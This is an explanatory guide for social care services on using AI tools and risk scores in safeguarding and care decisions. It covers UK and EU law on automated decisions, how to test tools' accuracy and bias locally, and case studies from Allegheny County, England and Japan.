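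The restriction is still open to argument, because a council could claim that legislation authorises its decisions and that protecting children is a substantial public interest. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London councils, advises organisations that use special category data to consider whether meaningful human involvement before the decision is the safest course. Private care providers face a further limit. The law now recognises safeguarding as a ready-made reason for them to use personal data, but they cannot rely on it to automate a significant decision.

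The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", but it doesn't define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), supplies five criteria. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
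- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks; and
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision before the organisation applies it, and the organisation should record how she was involved. Suppose a tool sorts 30 new referrals and a manager approves them all with one click. She has the authority to change the results, but she has not considered the facts of any case. Properly checking every tenth referral would not be enough, because the other 27 families would have had no human decision.

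The draft would also rule out the arrangements in Arkansas and Idaho. The ICO does not count designing a system as involvement in its later decisions, or entering the data if the system then decides, which is roughly what the nurses and assessors did. The draft is more precise than the policies in Green's review that called for "meaningful" involvement without defining the word. But all five criteria concern the conditions under which someone reviews a decision, and a reviewer could meet them all and still miss most of the errors.

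An Austrian ruling suggests what a court might look for when deciding whether processing was solely automated. According to Shoosmiths, the controls that counted against that finding were training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny, record-keeping, discussing results with the people concerned, a right to independent review, and moderation of decisions. Discussing the result with the person is the easiest for social workers to adopt, since they should already be doing it.

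The legal test for automated decisions suits risk scores better than summaries. In an example from the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026), a hospital system predicts how urgently patients need care and sorts them by urgency. The prediction is profiling, meaning automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour, and if nobody is meaningfully involved in the sorting, the hospital has made automated decisions. A council that let software close referrals would probably be making them too. The ICO thinks that using generative AI to summarise a meeting will usually fall outside the rules, because the summary is unlikely to have a significant effect. That may be true of a budget meeting, but in social care the meeting is often the assessment, and whoever decides on support may have only the summary to work from. A service that classified its tools by this legal test alone could approve the AI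 transcription tools that many councils use with too little scrutiny.

Under this test, a decision is no longer automated in law once a person is meaningfully involved, so the family loses the specific safeguards that apply to automated decisions. Oddly, a careful council therefore owes families less under these rules than one that automates everything. Families keep the general right to object when a public body uses their data for a public task. If they object, Shoosmiths explain, the council must stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue, so somebody has to review the practice. A council would do better to let every family see, question and contest what a tool produced, whether or not the decision legally counts as automated.

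The rules are not fully settled. The ICO, since renamed the Information Commission, published its draft for consultation on 31 March 2026, and Mayer Brown still described it as a draft on 27 November. It will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The government can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what counts as meaningful involvement. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

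### Scores and high-risk systems in the European Union

The EU has kept its own Article 22, which restricts decisions made about people by technical means without meaningful human involvement (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). The EU Court of Justice read it broadly in the SCHUFA case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman's credit score to a lender, which refused her a loan. When she asked how the agency had calculated the score, it withheld the details as a trade secret, much as Idaho did with its budget formula. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions.

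The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score worked and the agency would not have to explain it. The case concerned contracts and credit, so it is uncertain whether the ruling extends to child protection. But the reasoning fits a council that buys risk scores from a company and nearly always follows them. The judgment does not bind UK courts, although they may take it into account. UK law similarly requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether a person's involvement was meaningful.

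The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI systems themselves and puts the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The Act's introductory text mentions services for people who are old or depend on care, so a formula that set an older woman's hours of care would almost certainly be high-risk, while a translation tool would not. A system that only does narrow or preparatory work can be exempt from the high-risk class, unless it profiles people. The high-risk list does not name child protection, and whether it covers a score for a child's risk of removal may depend on whether protection is a "service" in this sense. If it is not, a tool that adjusts someone's cleaning hours could face stricter rules than one that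 helps to separate a family, which would be strange.

Three articles deal directly with oversight. Article 4 requires organisations that supply or use AI to take steps to ensure that their staff understand it well enough for their work. Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor how the systems perform, keep their logs for at least six months, and tell people when using a system to make or assist decisions about them. Article 26 comes closer than the UK criteria to reflecting a reviewer's need for support from her employer as well as permission to disagree.

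Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The duties on high-risk public services were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and replacing the Article 4 duty on organisations with one on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Services in the EU should check the Act's current text before planning around these dates. Councils in England do not have to follow the Act, though Articles 14 and 26 would make a useful checklist for buying a tool.

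### What professional standards already demand

Social workers in England were accountable for their use of AI before any of this guidance appeared. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), a chapter in the staff manual for adult services in Sutton, London, applies the professional standards of the regulator, Social Work England, to AI. Standard 3 makes social workers accountable for their practice. They must apply professional judgement within the law, update their digital skills, and keep clear, accurate records that show how they reached their decisions. Standard 5, on safe and respectful conduct, forbids them to use technology unlawfully or unethically.

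Social workers' duty to record how they reached a decision has the most practical effect. "The tool rated this family high risk" doesn't explain why a social worker recommended a protection plan. She has to be able to point to the injuries, the parents' account, the child's own words and her reasons for weighing them as she did. If she can't justify the recommendation without citing the software, she has probably let it make the decision.

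These standards do not cover most care workers in England, who are not on a professional register. Scotland's workforce regulator, the Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC), addresses care workers directly. *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026), which the SSSC adapted from Welsh guidance, tells workers to check AI recommendations before acting on them, never to use AI as their only source of information when supporting someone, and to report problems to their manager at once. It also tells them that they, not the AI, are responsible for their actions and decisions. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* likewise says final decisions should rest on workers' experience and judgement.

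The Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers in England, warns in *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* that staff may lack the training to check AI outputs and that accountability can be unclear when things go wrong. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* offers a better division of responsibility, in which the people responsible for a service should be able to understand, challenge and override what AI produces. They should not rely on it where nobody can explain or properly review the decision.

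Participants in Social Work England's round table wanted regulation to keep AI out of decisions about care altogether, but they disagreed about how detailed the rules should be. Some hoped that guidance could prevent mistakes from turning into disciplinary cases. Others worried that prescriptive guidance would be hard to reconcile with holding social workers accountable for their own use of AI, and would soon be out of date. Some preferred a few lasting principles. A rule that social workers must be able to justify every decision from the evidence, without relying on a tool's conclusion, would be easier to enforce than a ban on any role for AI, and would not need rewriting each time the software improved.

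## Testing whether a tool is reliable enough

A supplier's accuracy figure shows how a tool performed on the supplier's cases. Before relying on the tool, a council or care home needs to know how the tool performs on its own cases, with its own forms, accents and families. Even neighbouring towns can differ. In Japan, Hiroshima Prefecture used public records to build models that find children in difficulty, and compared one model for four municipalities with a separate model for each. The two approaches were about equally accurate when they used the same kinds of data. The separate models tended to do better when they could also use records that the four towns did not have in common, such as missed health checks.

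### The test in order

Practitioners can do much of the testing without any statistics, but some steps need an analyst or the supplier.

| Step | Who can do it |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the task and the errors that would hurt someone | Care workers and social workers, with people who use the service |
| 2. Collect local test cases | An analyst draws a random sample; practitioners add difficult cases |
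| 3. Set the correct answers without seeing the AI's | Experienced practitioners |
| 4. Set the pass mark | Managers, advised by practitioners and an analyst |
| 5. Run the tool and compare | Practitioners for text and sensors; an analyst for risk scores |
| 6. Break the results down by group | An analyst; the supplier if local numbers are too small |
| 7. Repeat after each software update | The supplier gives notice; practitioners and the analyst rerun the test |

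Staff should first define the tool's task specifically enough to test. "Summarises assessments" is too vague, but "drafts a summary of a home visit, for the social worker who was there to correct by the next day" makes clear who will read the draft and who could notice a mistake. Staff then list the errors that would hurt someone. For a visit summary, these might include a missing allergy or a threat attributed to the wrong brother. Minor errors, such as misspelt street names, can go on a separate list. Care workers should help to write the list of harmful errors, since they see what happens when a record is wrong.

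The test cases should come from the service's recent work and must not be in the tool's training data. An analyst should draw most of them at random, because staff who pick "typical" cases tend to remember the tidy or dramatic ones. Practitioners can add hard cases, such as a visit where three people talk at once, but the analyst should count these separately so that they don't distort the everyday error rate. Each case should contain only what staff knew at the time, because later information, such as a hospital report added to a referral file, could give the tool the answer.

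Two experienced workers then decide the correct answer for each case, working separately and without seeing the AI's output. If they saw it first, automation bias could lead them to agree with it, and the test would partly measure how persuasive the tool is. If the two disagree on, say, 15 cases in 100, a third person should settle those, and the service should remember that some of its "correct" answers are matters of opinion.

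A risk score is judged against what later happened to the child, but this standard is not fully reliable. A low score will count as correct if the child was harmed and nobody found out, and a high score will look like a false warning if the council protected the child in time.

Managers should set the pass mark before anyone runs the tool, because a disappointing result tempts people to lower the standard. The UK government's *Guidance for developing data analytics tools* (2024), written for local authorities in children's social care, makes setting success criteria the first step of any evaluation. It also advises councils to find out how accurate their existing process is. A tool that misses ten out of 50 endangered children is an improvement if a council's managers miss 15 of the same 50, but it is worse than the existing process if they miss only five.

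The guidance describes a test on past cases followed by a pilot on live ones. In the pilot, the service should at first hide the tool's output from the people who make the decisions, because once they act on a warning, nobody can tell what would have happened without it.

The analyst then compares results by sex, ethnicity, disability, age and language, because a tool that works well on average can still work badly for a small group. When a supplier does the testing, the UK government wants accuracy figures for different groups as well as for the whole population. It recommends contract terms that require the supplier to test the tool on a representative sample of local people.

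A care home with 30 residents can't do all of this, but it can still try out a fall sensor. A care worker slides slowly to the floor beside a bed ten times, drops a heavy book ten times, and writes down what the sensor reports. It would be encouraging if the sensor detected all ten falls, but a sensor that misses a quarter of slow falls would still detect all ten about one time in 18. A fit care worker also doesn't fall like a frail woman of 84, so the home should ask the supplier for results from real falls.

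### What happens to 1,000 referrals

Suppose a council receives referrals for 1,000 children, 50 of whom will suffer serious harm. A risk score detects 80% of those 50 and correctly clears 90% of the other 950. It therefore gives 40 true warnings and 95 false ones, and misses ten children who will be harmed. Only about 30% of its 135 warnings are right.

The figure is lower than the 80% or 90% many people would expect because 19 children are safe for every one who is not. Even a modest error rate among the safe children therefore produces more false warnings than there are real cases. The all-clears are much more reliable. The tool is wrong about ten of the 865 children it clears, or 1.2%, compared with a 5% risk for the average referral. But those ten children could die if a manager took the all-clear as a reason to stop looking.

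The tool classifies 895 of the 1,000 referrals correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 89.5% accuracy, even though a tool that never warned about anyone would be 95% accurate.

The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common harm is among the test cases. The table shows the same tool applied to four groups of 1,000 referrals.

| Children who will suffer serious harm | True warnings | False warnings | Misses | Warnings that are right |
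|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 10 | 30% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 100 | 89% |

A supplier that tested its tool on equal numbers of harmed and unharmed children could report that 89% of its warnings were right. Only 30% of the same tool's warnings would be right on the council's real referrals, where 50 children in 1,000 come to serious harm. Councils should therefore ask what mix of cases was used to calculate any such figure.

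A service can usually detect more children in danger by lowering the score that triggers a warning. If the tool then detects 90% of these children but correctly clears only 80% of the rest, it finds 45 children instead of 40 and gives 190 false warnings instead of 95. Whether finding five more children justifies 95 more false warnings depends on what a warning sets off. A phone call to the school does a family little harm, but an unannounced visit from a social worker and a police officer does a lot. Managers have to make this choice when they set the score, and an analyst can only tell them what each option involves.

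Small numbers make all these percentages uncertain. If a tool finds 40 of 50 harmed children, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. If five of the 50 are disabled and it finds four of them, the rate for disabled children could be anywhere from 28% to 99%, a range too wide to be of much use to the council. Several councils could pool their results, or require the supplier to do so. An analyst can also get a more precise detection rate by including extra past cases in which a child came to harm, but must then use the real 5% rate of harm when working out how many warnings will be right.

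### Twenty-four models that failed in England

The best-known English test of predictive models followed much of this procedure. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, built models with four local authorities and published the results in September 2020. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) summarises the study. For cases where a social worker was deciding whether to intervene, the models predicted whether the case would escalate later, for example to a child protection plan. The researchers tested the models on cases that had not been used to build them but whose outcomes were already known.

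Before the analysis, the researchers set a pass mark of 0.65 for "average precision". Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Average precision combines the precision at every threshold, from warning about only the highest-scoring child to warning about enough children to catch every real case. The score is low if identifying more of the children at risk means adding many false warnings. Random guessing would score roughly the proportion of children at risk, which was between 2% and 7% for seven of the eight outcomes and at most 17% for the eighth.

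None of the 24 models passed, but ten scored above 0.65 on another common measure, "area under the curve". This is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child whose case escalates than to one whose case does not, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers called these results an "easy win" because they mainly reflected the models' success at recognising the many children who were not at risk. If the researchers had chosen their measure after seeing the results, they could have reported that ten models passed.

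On average, the models missed four in five of the children at risk, and six in ten of their warnings were wrong, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. Among 1,000 referrals with 50 children at risk, that would mean ten true warnings, 15 false ones and 40 missed children. The warnings would be right 40% of the time, compared with 30% in the worked example. A council that compared the two tools only on how often their warnings were right would therefore choose the one that misses four times as many children.

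The study is weak evidence about today's AI. Adding text from social workers' reports did not reliably improve the 2020 models, but current language models read text far better. The researchers did not claim to settle whether machine learning could ever work in children's social care. Their warning about records may still apply. Michael Sanders, who ran the organisation, told Community Care that text was especially likely to change over time, as staff left and councils adopted new systems and ways of working. A tool can therefore become less accurate even if its software stays the same, so a council should also repeat its test after a major change in its own practice.

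### Japan's shelved tool

After about three years of work on a national tool, Japan's government tested it and decided not to release it. The tool was meant to help staff at child guidance centres, the local offices that handle reports of abuse, decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. The project cost about ¥1 billion, according to *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment* (Kishimoto and Kudo, 2025). The tool was trained on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff filled in 91 items about a case, and the tool scored the need for custody and the risk of further abuse from 0 to 100.

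Nomura Research Institute (2025) describes the trial in *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業*, a report on digital technology in the centres. In September and October 2024, ten authorities provided 100 past cases. Staff re-enacted the emergency meeting at which they would decide on custody, and entered what they had known at the time. Senior staff who regularly made these decisions then judged the scores. They thought the custody score was right in 37 cases, too low in 41 and too high in 13. In eight cases, the tool gave a range too wide to be useful. They rated the score for further abuse somewhat better, judging it right in 49 cases and too low in 36.

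Most of the problems came from the form. Staff could tick the same box for a graze as for several old and new bruises. They had no box for a child who was frightened of a parent, or for one who had lost weight through serious neglect but was still above the form's cut-off. They also could not enter some facts that made a child safer, such as grandparents who could take the child in, so some scores were too high. Nomura Research Institute doubted that more training data or a better algorithm would make the tool accurate enough, because the form left out too much of each case.

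The trial's expert panel supported postponing the national release. To be released, the tool had to produce reasonably accurate scores, give no high-risk case a low score, and be usable by staff in the time available. Staff mostly found the workload acceptable, so the tool failed on accuracy. The conditions gave no figure for "reasonably accurate". The second condition was clear, but a trial of 100 cases could not have proved that the tool met it. Even if none of 100 high-risk cases had received a low score, the true rate of low scores among such cases could still have been about 3%.

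The 37% figure is an imperfect measure of the tool's accuracy because the senior staff saw each score before judging it. The score may have influenced some of them, while others may have defended what their centre had done. The centres also chose cases to cover different kinds of abuse and different outcomes, so the sample did not reflect an ordinary month's cases. Still, these flaws probably don't explain all 41 scores that experienced staff thought too low. Staff would probably have noticed the missing boxes much earlier if they had tried the questions on a few dozen local cases before anyone trained a model.

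Kishimoto and Kudo recommend deciding in advance when to start using a tool, and when and how to withdraw it. They think Japanese officials find it hard to stop a project because stopping means admitting a mistake. A council that has announced an AI programme to its councillors may have the same difficulty. Japan's government is still pursuing AI for this work, and now plans to develop software that transcribes and summarises interviews. Such software needs a different kind of test.

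### Four kinds of error in a note

A single accuracy figure for AI-written notes mixes together errors with very different consequences. Staff should count four kinds separately.

| Error | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Word error | "She can't manage the stairs" becomes "She can manage the stairs" | Compare the transcript with the recording |
| Critical omission | The summary leaves out that a violent former partner still has a key | List the essential facts from the recording, then look for each one in the summary |
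| Invented statement | "He denies feeling low", when nobody asked him | Trace every statement in the summary back to the recording |
| Changed tone | "I'd rather wash myself" becomes "refuses personal care" | Ask one person to judge the urgency from the summary and another from the recording |

The usual measure of transcription accuracy, the word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. It gives writing "can" for "can't" the same weight as writing "a" for "the". In an assessment of 8,000 words, the mistake about the stairs would produce an error rate of about 0.01%, but a woman could still lose her stairlift because of it.

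Checking a summary takes two passes, one for invented details and one for omissions. A reviewer who starts from the summary can find inventions but will probably miss omissions, because nothing in the text shows what was left out. To find them, someone has to listen to the recording and list the essential facts before reading the draft. Social workers have reported serious errors in live use, but their reports don't provide an error rate, because nobody counts the accurate notes or the mistakes that went unnoticed.

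The test should include the speakers whose words the software is most likely to transcribe wrongly. Staff can use scripted conversations, because they know in advance what the transcript should contain and don't have to record anyone's private life. Colleagues with strong regional accents can read some of the scripts. With an interpreter, staff should check whether the tool handles two languages and keeps the interpreter's own remarks separate from the family's words. For speech impairment, a volunteer whose speech has been affected by a stroke is a better test than an actor. Staff should check whether the draft marks words the tool could not recognise or fills the gap with invented text that reads smoothly. With several speakers, the main danger is that the tool attributes words to the wrong person. The record has to show who said "I hit him", for example, even if a father, a mother and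 a teenager all interrupt each other.

### What 60 clean notes prove

Suppose staff check 60 AI-written notes, drawn at random, and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%. If one note in 20 contained a serious error, the chance of drawing 60 clean notes would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 4.6%, which is unlikely but possible. Statisticians use a short cut called the rule of three. When a sample contains no errors, three divided by the number of cases gives roughly the highest plausible error rate, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 60 notes, that is 5%.

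In a service that writes 2,000 notes a year, a 5% error rate would mean 100 notes with a serious error. Staff would need to check 300 notes and find no serious errors to lower the limit to 1%, and 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A single serious error among the 60 notes would raise the limit to just under 8%.

The rule assumes that the reviewers find every serious error. If they find only half, the true rate could be as high as about 10% even when all 60 notes appear clean. A service that hasn't separately tested its reviewers can't assume that the notes they passed are free of serious errors. The rule also applies separately to each kind of conversation. If the 60 notes included 15 each from conversations with strong accents, interpreters, speech impairment and several speakers, the error rate for any one of the four could still be as high as about 18% after a clean result.

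Even a small provider can expose a bad tool by checking 60 notes. If serious errors occurred in one note in ten, the chance of finding none in 60 would be about one in 550. But 60 clean notes are not enough to justify sending notes into the record unread.

### Changing Mrs Smith to Mr Smith

Some errors, such as gender bias, do not show up in any single note, however carefully someone checks it. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for this bias using descriptions of older people's needs that social workers at a London council had written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used an AI model to copy each description with the person's sex changed, so that an 87-year-old Mrs Smith with poor mobility became an 87-year-old Mr Smith with the same problem. Rickman excluded descriptions that would no longer make sense, such as those mentioning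 a mastectomy, and pairs that failed an automatic check for other differences.

Four language models then summarised both descriptions in each of the remaining 617 pairs, at six different lengths. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, dated from 2024, and the other two from 2019. Because the paired descriptions differed only in the sex of the person described, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

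Llama 3's summaries showed no differences between men and women on any measure, but Gemma's used about 8% more mental health terms and about 5% more physical health terms for men than for women. Gemma's summaries described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once, and used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

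Nearly all the differences in diagnoses came from omission. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original description. The four models added one 18 times in almost 1.6 million opportunities. A social worker who checked the woman's summary against her record would have found nothing false in it, since she did have health complications. The social worker would have seen the problem only by comparing her summary with the man's. If a manager used the two summaries to decide whose needs were more urgent, the man could get help sooner.

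The study did not check whether the summaries affected real decisions, so that harm is plausible but unproven. The descriptions were short, between 200 and 500 words, and came from one council. The models were small and are now old, so the results don't show which company's current products are fair. Bias also varied with the task, and Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text. Gender bias is common. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reports that 15 of the 16 studies that tested for it in medicine found some. But Llama 3's result on the care records suggests that a council can reasonably demand a model without measurable bias on the council's own work.

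An analyst could repeat the test locally, since Rickman published the code. A social worker can try a few pairs by hand, but these models produce slightly different text each time they run, so a few pairs aren't enough to tell bias from chance. An analyst could also use the method to compare ethnic groups, although changing a name and a few words would be a cruder test where culture or language affects the care someone needs.

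### After a software update

Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year, were similar in size and did the same job, but only one model's output played down women's illnesses. A supplier that replaced the model in its product could therefore introduce a bias that staff had already tested for and ruled out, even though the product's name and screens might stay the same.

The contract should require the supplier to say which model the product uses, give notice before changing it, and keep the old version available until the service has tested the new one. The service should keep its test cases private, because a supplier that has seen them can adjust the software to pass. It should also replace some of the cases each year as its forms and population change.

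The repeat test can be smaller than the original. Practitioners can rerun the scripted conversations in an afternoon, and the analyst can compare the old and new results on the same cases. Running each case several times shows whether a difference is larger than the software's normal variation. If the new version falls below the pass mark, the service should go back to the old version or stop using the tool for that task until the supplier has fixed it.

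## Using a risk score in a safeguarding decision

Even a tool that passes its tests gives misleading scores for some families, so a manager who reads a score has to judge whether it is misleading for that family. The most useful example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used since August 2016 to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. It was the first automated model of its kind in child protection, and several teams of researchers have studied how staff use it.

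### How the county calculates a score

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a referral alleges abuse as the state defines it, so the score plays no part in those decisions. The county can choose whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect and made up 85% of the referrals in Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan's *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026). Erin Dalton, who directs the county's Department of Human Services, argues in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that nobody should have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with such imperfect information.

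A call screener takes the report, checks the names against the county's databases and reads the family's history. The screener runs the tool only after these steps. The model draws on records about everyone named in the referral, including parents, other household members and alleged perpetrators. The records cover earlier referrals, courts, jail, mental health and drug treatment, and the child's birth. Race is not an input, and the county stopped using welfare benefit records in November 2018.

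The model estimates how likely a court is to order each child's removal from the home within two years if the county investigates. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest. The first version also predicted whether someone would refer the child again. The county dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

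At the extremes, the screener sees a label instead of a number. A score of 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the home, triggers a "high-risk protocol" that makes investigation the default. A score of 1 to 12, if every child is at least seven, triggers a "low-risk protocol" that makes dismissing the referral the default. The county has changed these cut-offs over the years.

The screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor decides. Staff can dismiss a referral under the high-risk protocol only if the supervisor approves an override and they type their reasons into a text box. Overrides are common. Staff followed the default in only 61% of the referrals that the tool marked for investigation between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). If the county investigates,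 the investigator never sees the score, so it cannot influence her findings.

### A removal in two years and danger tonight

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. This is misleading, because the model predicts removal from home, which depends on what officials discover and decide as well as on the danger to the child. A family that the county already watches closely is more likely to lose a child, partly because officials are watching. A screener made this point in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022), a study of how staff use the tool.

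The time span is different too. A manager with a new referral needs to know whether the child is safe today, and history is little help in judging a danger that began last week. The Allegheny model includes the new allegation only as a broad category, such as "neglect" or "caregiver substance abuse". A similar tool in Larimer County, Colorado, leaves out the new allegation.

A score from 1 to 20 can also sound more alarming than the forecast behind it. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports that a score of 1 on the Colorado tool means that fewer than one child in 200 will be removed from home within two years, a score of 15 means 14 in 100, and a score of 20 means 48 in 100. So slightly more than half of the children with the highest score are likely to stay at home. The screen displayed these percentages, but staff seem to have discussed only the score. A service that uses a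 score should train staff to state the probability ("about one in seven") instead of the score ("a fifteen").

The risk score still provides some information about harm. In Colorado, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that doctors and researchers associate with maltreatment. A manager who ignored the score because it predicts the wrong thing would lose that information.

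### The order of work

A manager can question a score more easily if they already have a view to compare it with. The steps below suit the decision on a new referral, which a manager in England must make within one working day.

1. **Read the referral.** Note what the caller saw or heard, when, and which child it concerns.
2. **Write down a provisional view.** Two sentences are enough: what should happen next, and what fact would change that.
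3. **Look at the score.** Read it as a probability of a named outcome, such as removal within two years.
4. **List what the score leaves out.** Check whose records could be raising it, how old they are and whether those people still see the child. If the score is low, check whether the family has lived here long enough to have records.
5. **Seek the missing fact.** This usually means a call to the school, the health visitor or the police. If nobody can supply the fact in time, it remains unknown, and the manager should not treat silence as good news.
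6. **Decide.** Apply the legal threshold to the evidence about this child.
7. **Record why.** State the evidence, the score, and the reason for following it or departing from it.

If the referral describes immediate danger, the manager acts at once and looks at the score later, if at all.

Staff in both Allegheny and Larimer hear the allegation before they see the score, so the main addition here is writing down their view. A written record helps because people do not reliably report their own changes of mind. One Allegheny screener told Kawakami and colleagues that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from dismissing a referral to investigating it after seeing a high score, though not one high enough to set a default.

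### A score of 19 and a man who has left

Two invented cases show how the steps would work in an English council that uses a score like Allegheny's. In the first, a school reports that Liam, aged nine, has arrived hungry four times this month and falls asleep in lessons. The manager writes: "There is no sign of immediate danger. The family may need help. I would change my view if there is violence at home." Then she looks at the score, which is 19.

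The file contains seven referrals from 2018 to 2021, all about violence by Craig, who was then living with Liam's mother. In 2022 the mother told a social worker that he had moved out. The old referrals can raise the score whether or not he has left, and if staff list him on the new referral, his convictions can raise it further. Allegheny staff saw a similar effect in the case of a mother who had no history with the county. Adding the father to the referral turned the result into a default investigation because he had children with other women who had a history there.

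The manager needs to know whether Craig still sees Liam. The mother's word isn't enough, since she may be afraid of Craig. The manager asks the school who collects Liam and asks the police about recent calls to the address, and a social worker speaks to Liam and his mother separately. If the school says that Craig was at the gate last Thursday, the hunger and tiredness look more worrying, and the manager calls a strategy discussion.

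If nobody has seen him for four years, she offers the family an assessment for support and records her reason: "Score 19, probably because of 2018–21 referrals about C. No contact since 2022 according to school, police, mother and Liam. Current concern is food and sleep." This note is specific enough for a colleague to check each part, unlike "score too high".

Unless the tool shows what drove the score, the manager can only guess, and may guess wrong. Allegheny staff widely believed that more people on a referral meant a higher score, but the model lowers its estimate as the number of children rises. The old violence may still affect Liam, so it belongs in the assessment even if Craig has gone for good.

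### A score of 2 and a family with few records

In the second case, a teaching assistant reports that Ella, who is five, said her uncle hit her with a belt. He came to stay two weeks ago. The family moved to the area last autumn, and the score is 2.

The manager's provisional view is that Ella may be suffering significant harm and that the council must act today. The low score gives her no reason to change that view, because the council holds few records on the family, who are new, and none on the uncle. The manager needs to find out where he is now, whether there are other children in the home, and what the family's previous council knows. But she should not wait for that council to reply before she calls the police and health services into a strategy discussion. She writes in her note that the low score reflects missing records.

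In a similar case in Allegheny, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit. Staff decided to investigate. Trainers in Larimer prepared staff for the same problem with the example of a child who has no history but is the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse. State law requires an investigation, whatever the score. In their opposite example, a child had a long history and a high score, but the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

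A four-year-old girl died in Tsu, in Japan's Mie Prefecture, in May 2023. Japanese press reports said that the prefecture's own AI system had put the need to take her into temporary custody at 39% the year before. This system was separate from the national tool that the government later shelved. Officials left her at home and then went about a year without seeing her in person. This doesn't establish that the score caused their decision, but 39% is hardly reassuring when a child's safety is at stake, and a single score can't replace seeing the child again. A manager who leaves a child at home after a serious concern should set a date by which someone will see the child.

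### When the screen displayed the wrong score

It is hard to test whether staff can tell when a score is wrong, because giving them false scores about real children would be unethical. A software fault in Allegheny accidentally created such a test. After the launch in 2016, the system sometimes entered zeros where a family had a history and made other mistakes, so screeners saw some scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what staff decided on 11,802 referrals up to December 2017.

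Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been the same. The visits supported their judgment, as the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score in this range was falsely low, compared with 15% of the other families investigated.

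Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals that the screen marked "mandatory", and 57% of those wrongly given that label. Some of these families may have needed a visit for other reasons. Below the highest scores, though, staff showed little sign of correcting inflated ones. Their discretion seems to have protected children whose scores were too low better than it protected families whose scores were too high.

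The researchers suggest that staff caught as much as they did because the correct records were still available in the county's data system and the screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. Neither condition is guaranteed elsewhere. When Kawakami and colleagues visited later, four of the nine screeners they interviewed had never done the job without the tool. A council that gave its managers a score and a short summary, without easy access to the file, should not expect the same result.

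Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing those nine screeners and four supervisors. Their observations support the explanation that staff compare the score with facts the model lacks. In one case, a child's father had raised the score, but staff knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In others, separated parents had repeatedly reported each other during a custody dispute, and each report added to the history the model used.

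But the interviews suggest that workers were less independent than the figures from the software fault indicate. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the high-risk protocol. Some workers said they had gone along with a score against their own judgement to avoid standing out. The designers meant the written reasons for an override to make staff stop and think, but staff found writing them tedious and doubted that anyone used them. Workers also said they disagreed with the tool less than they once had.

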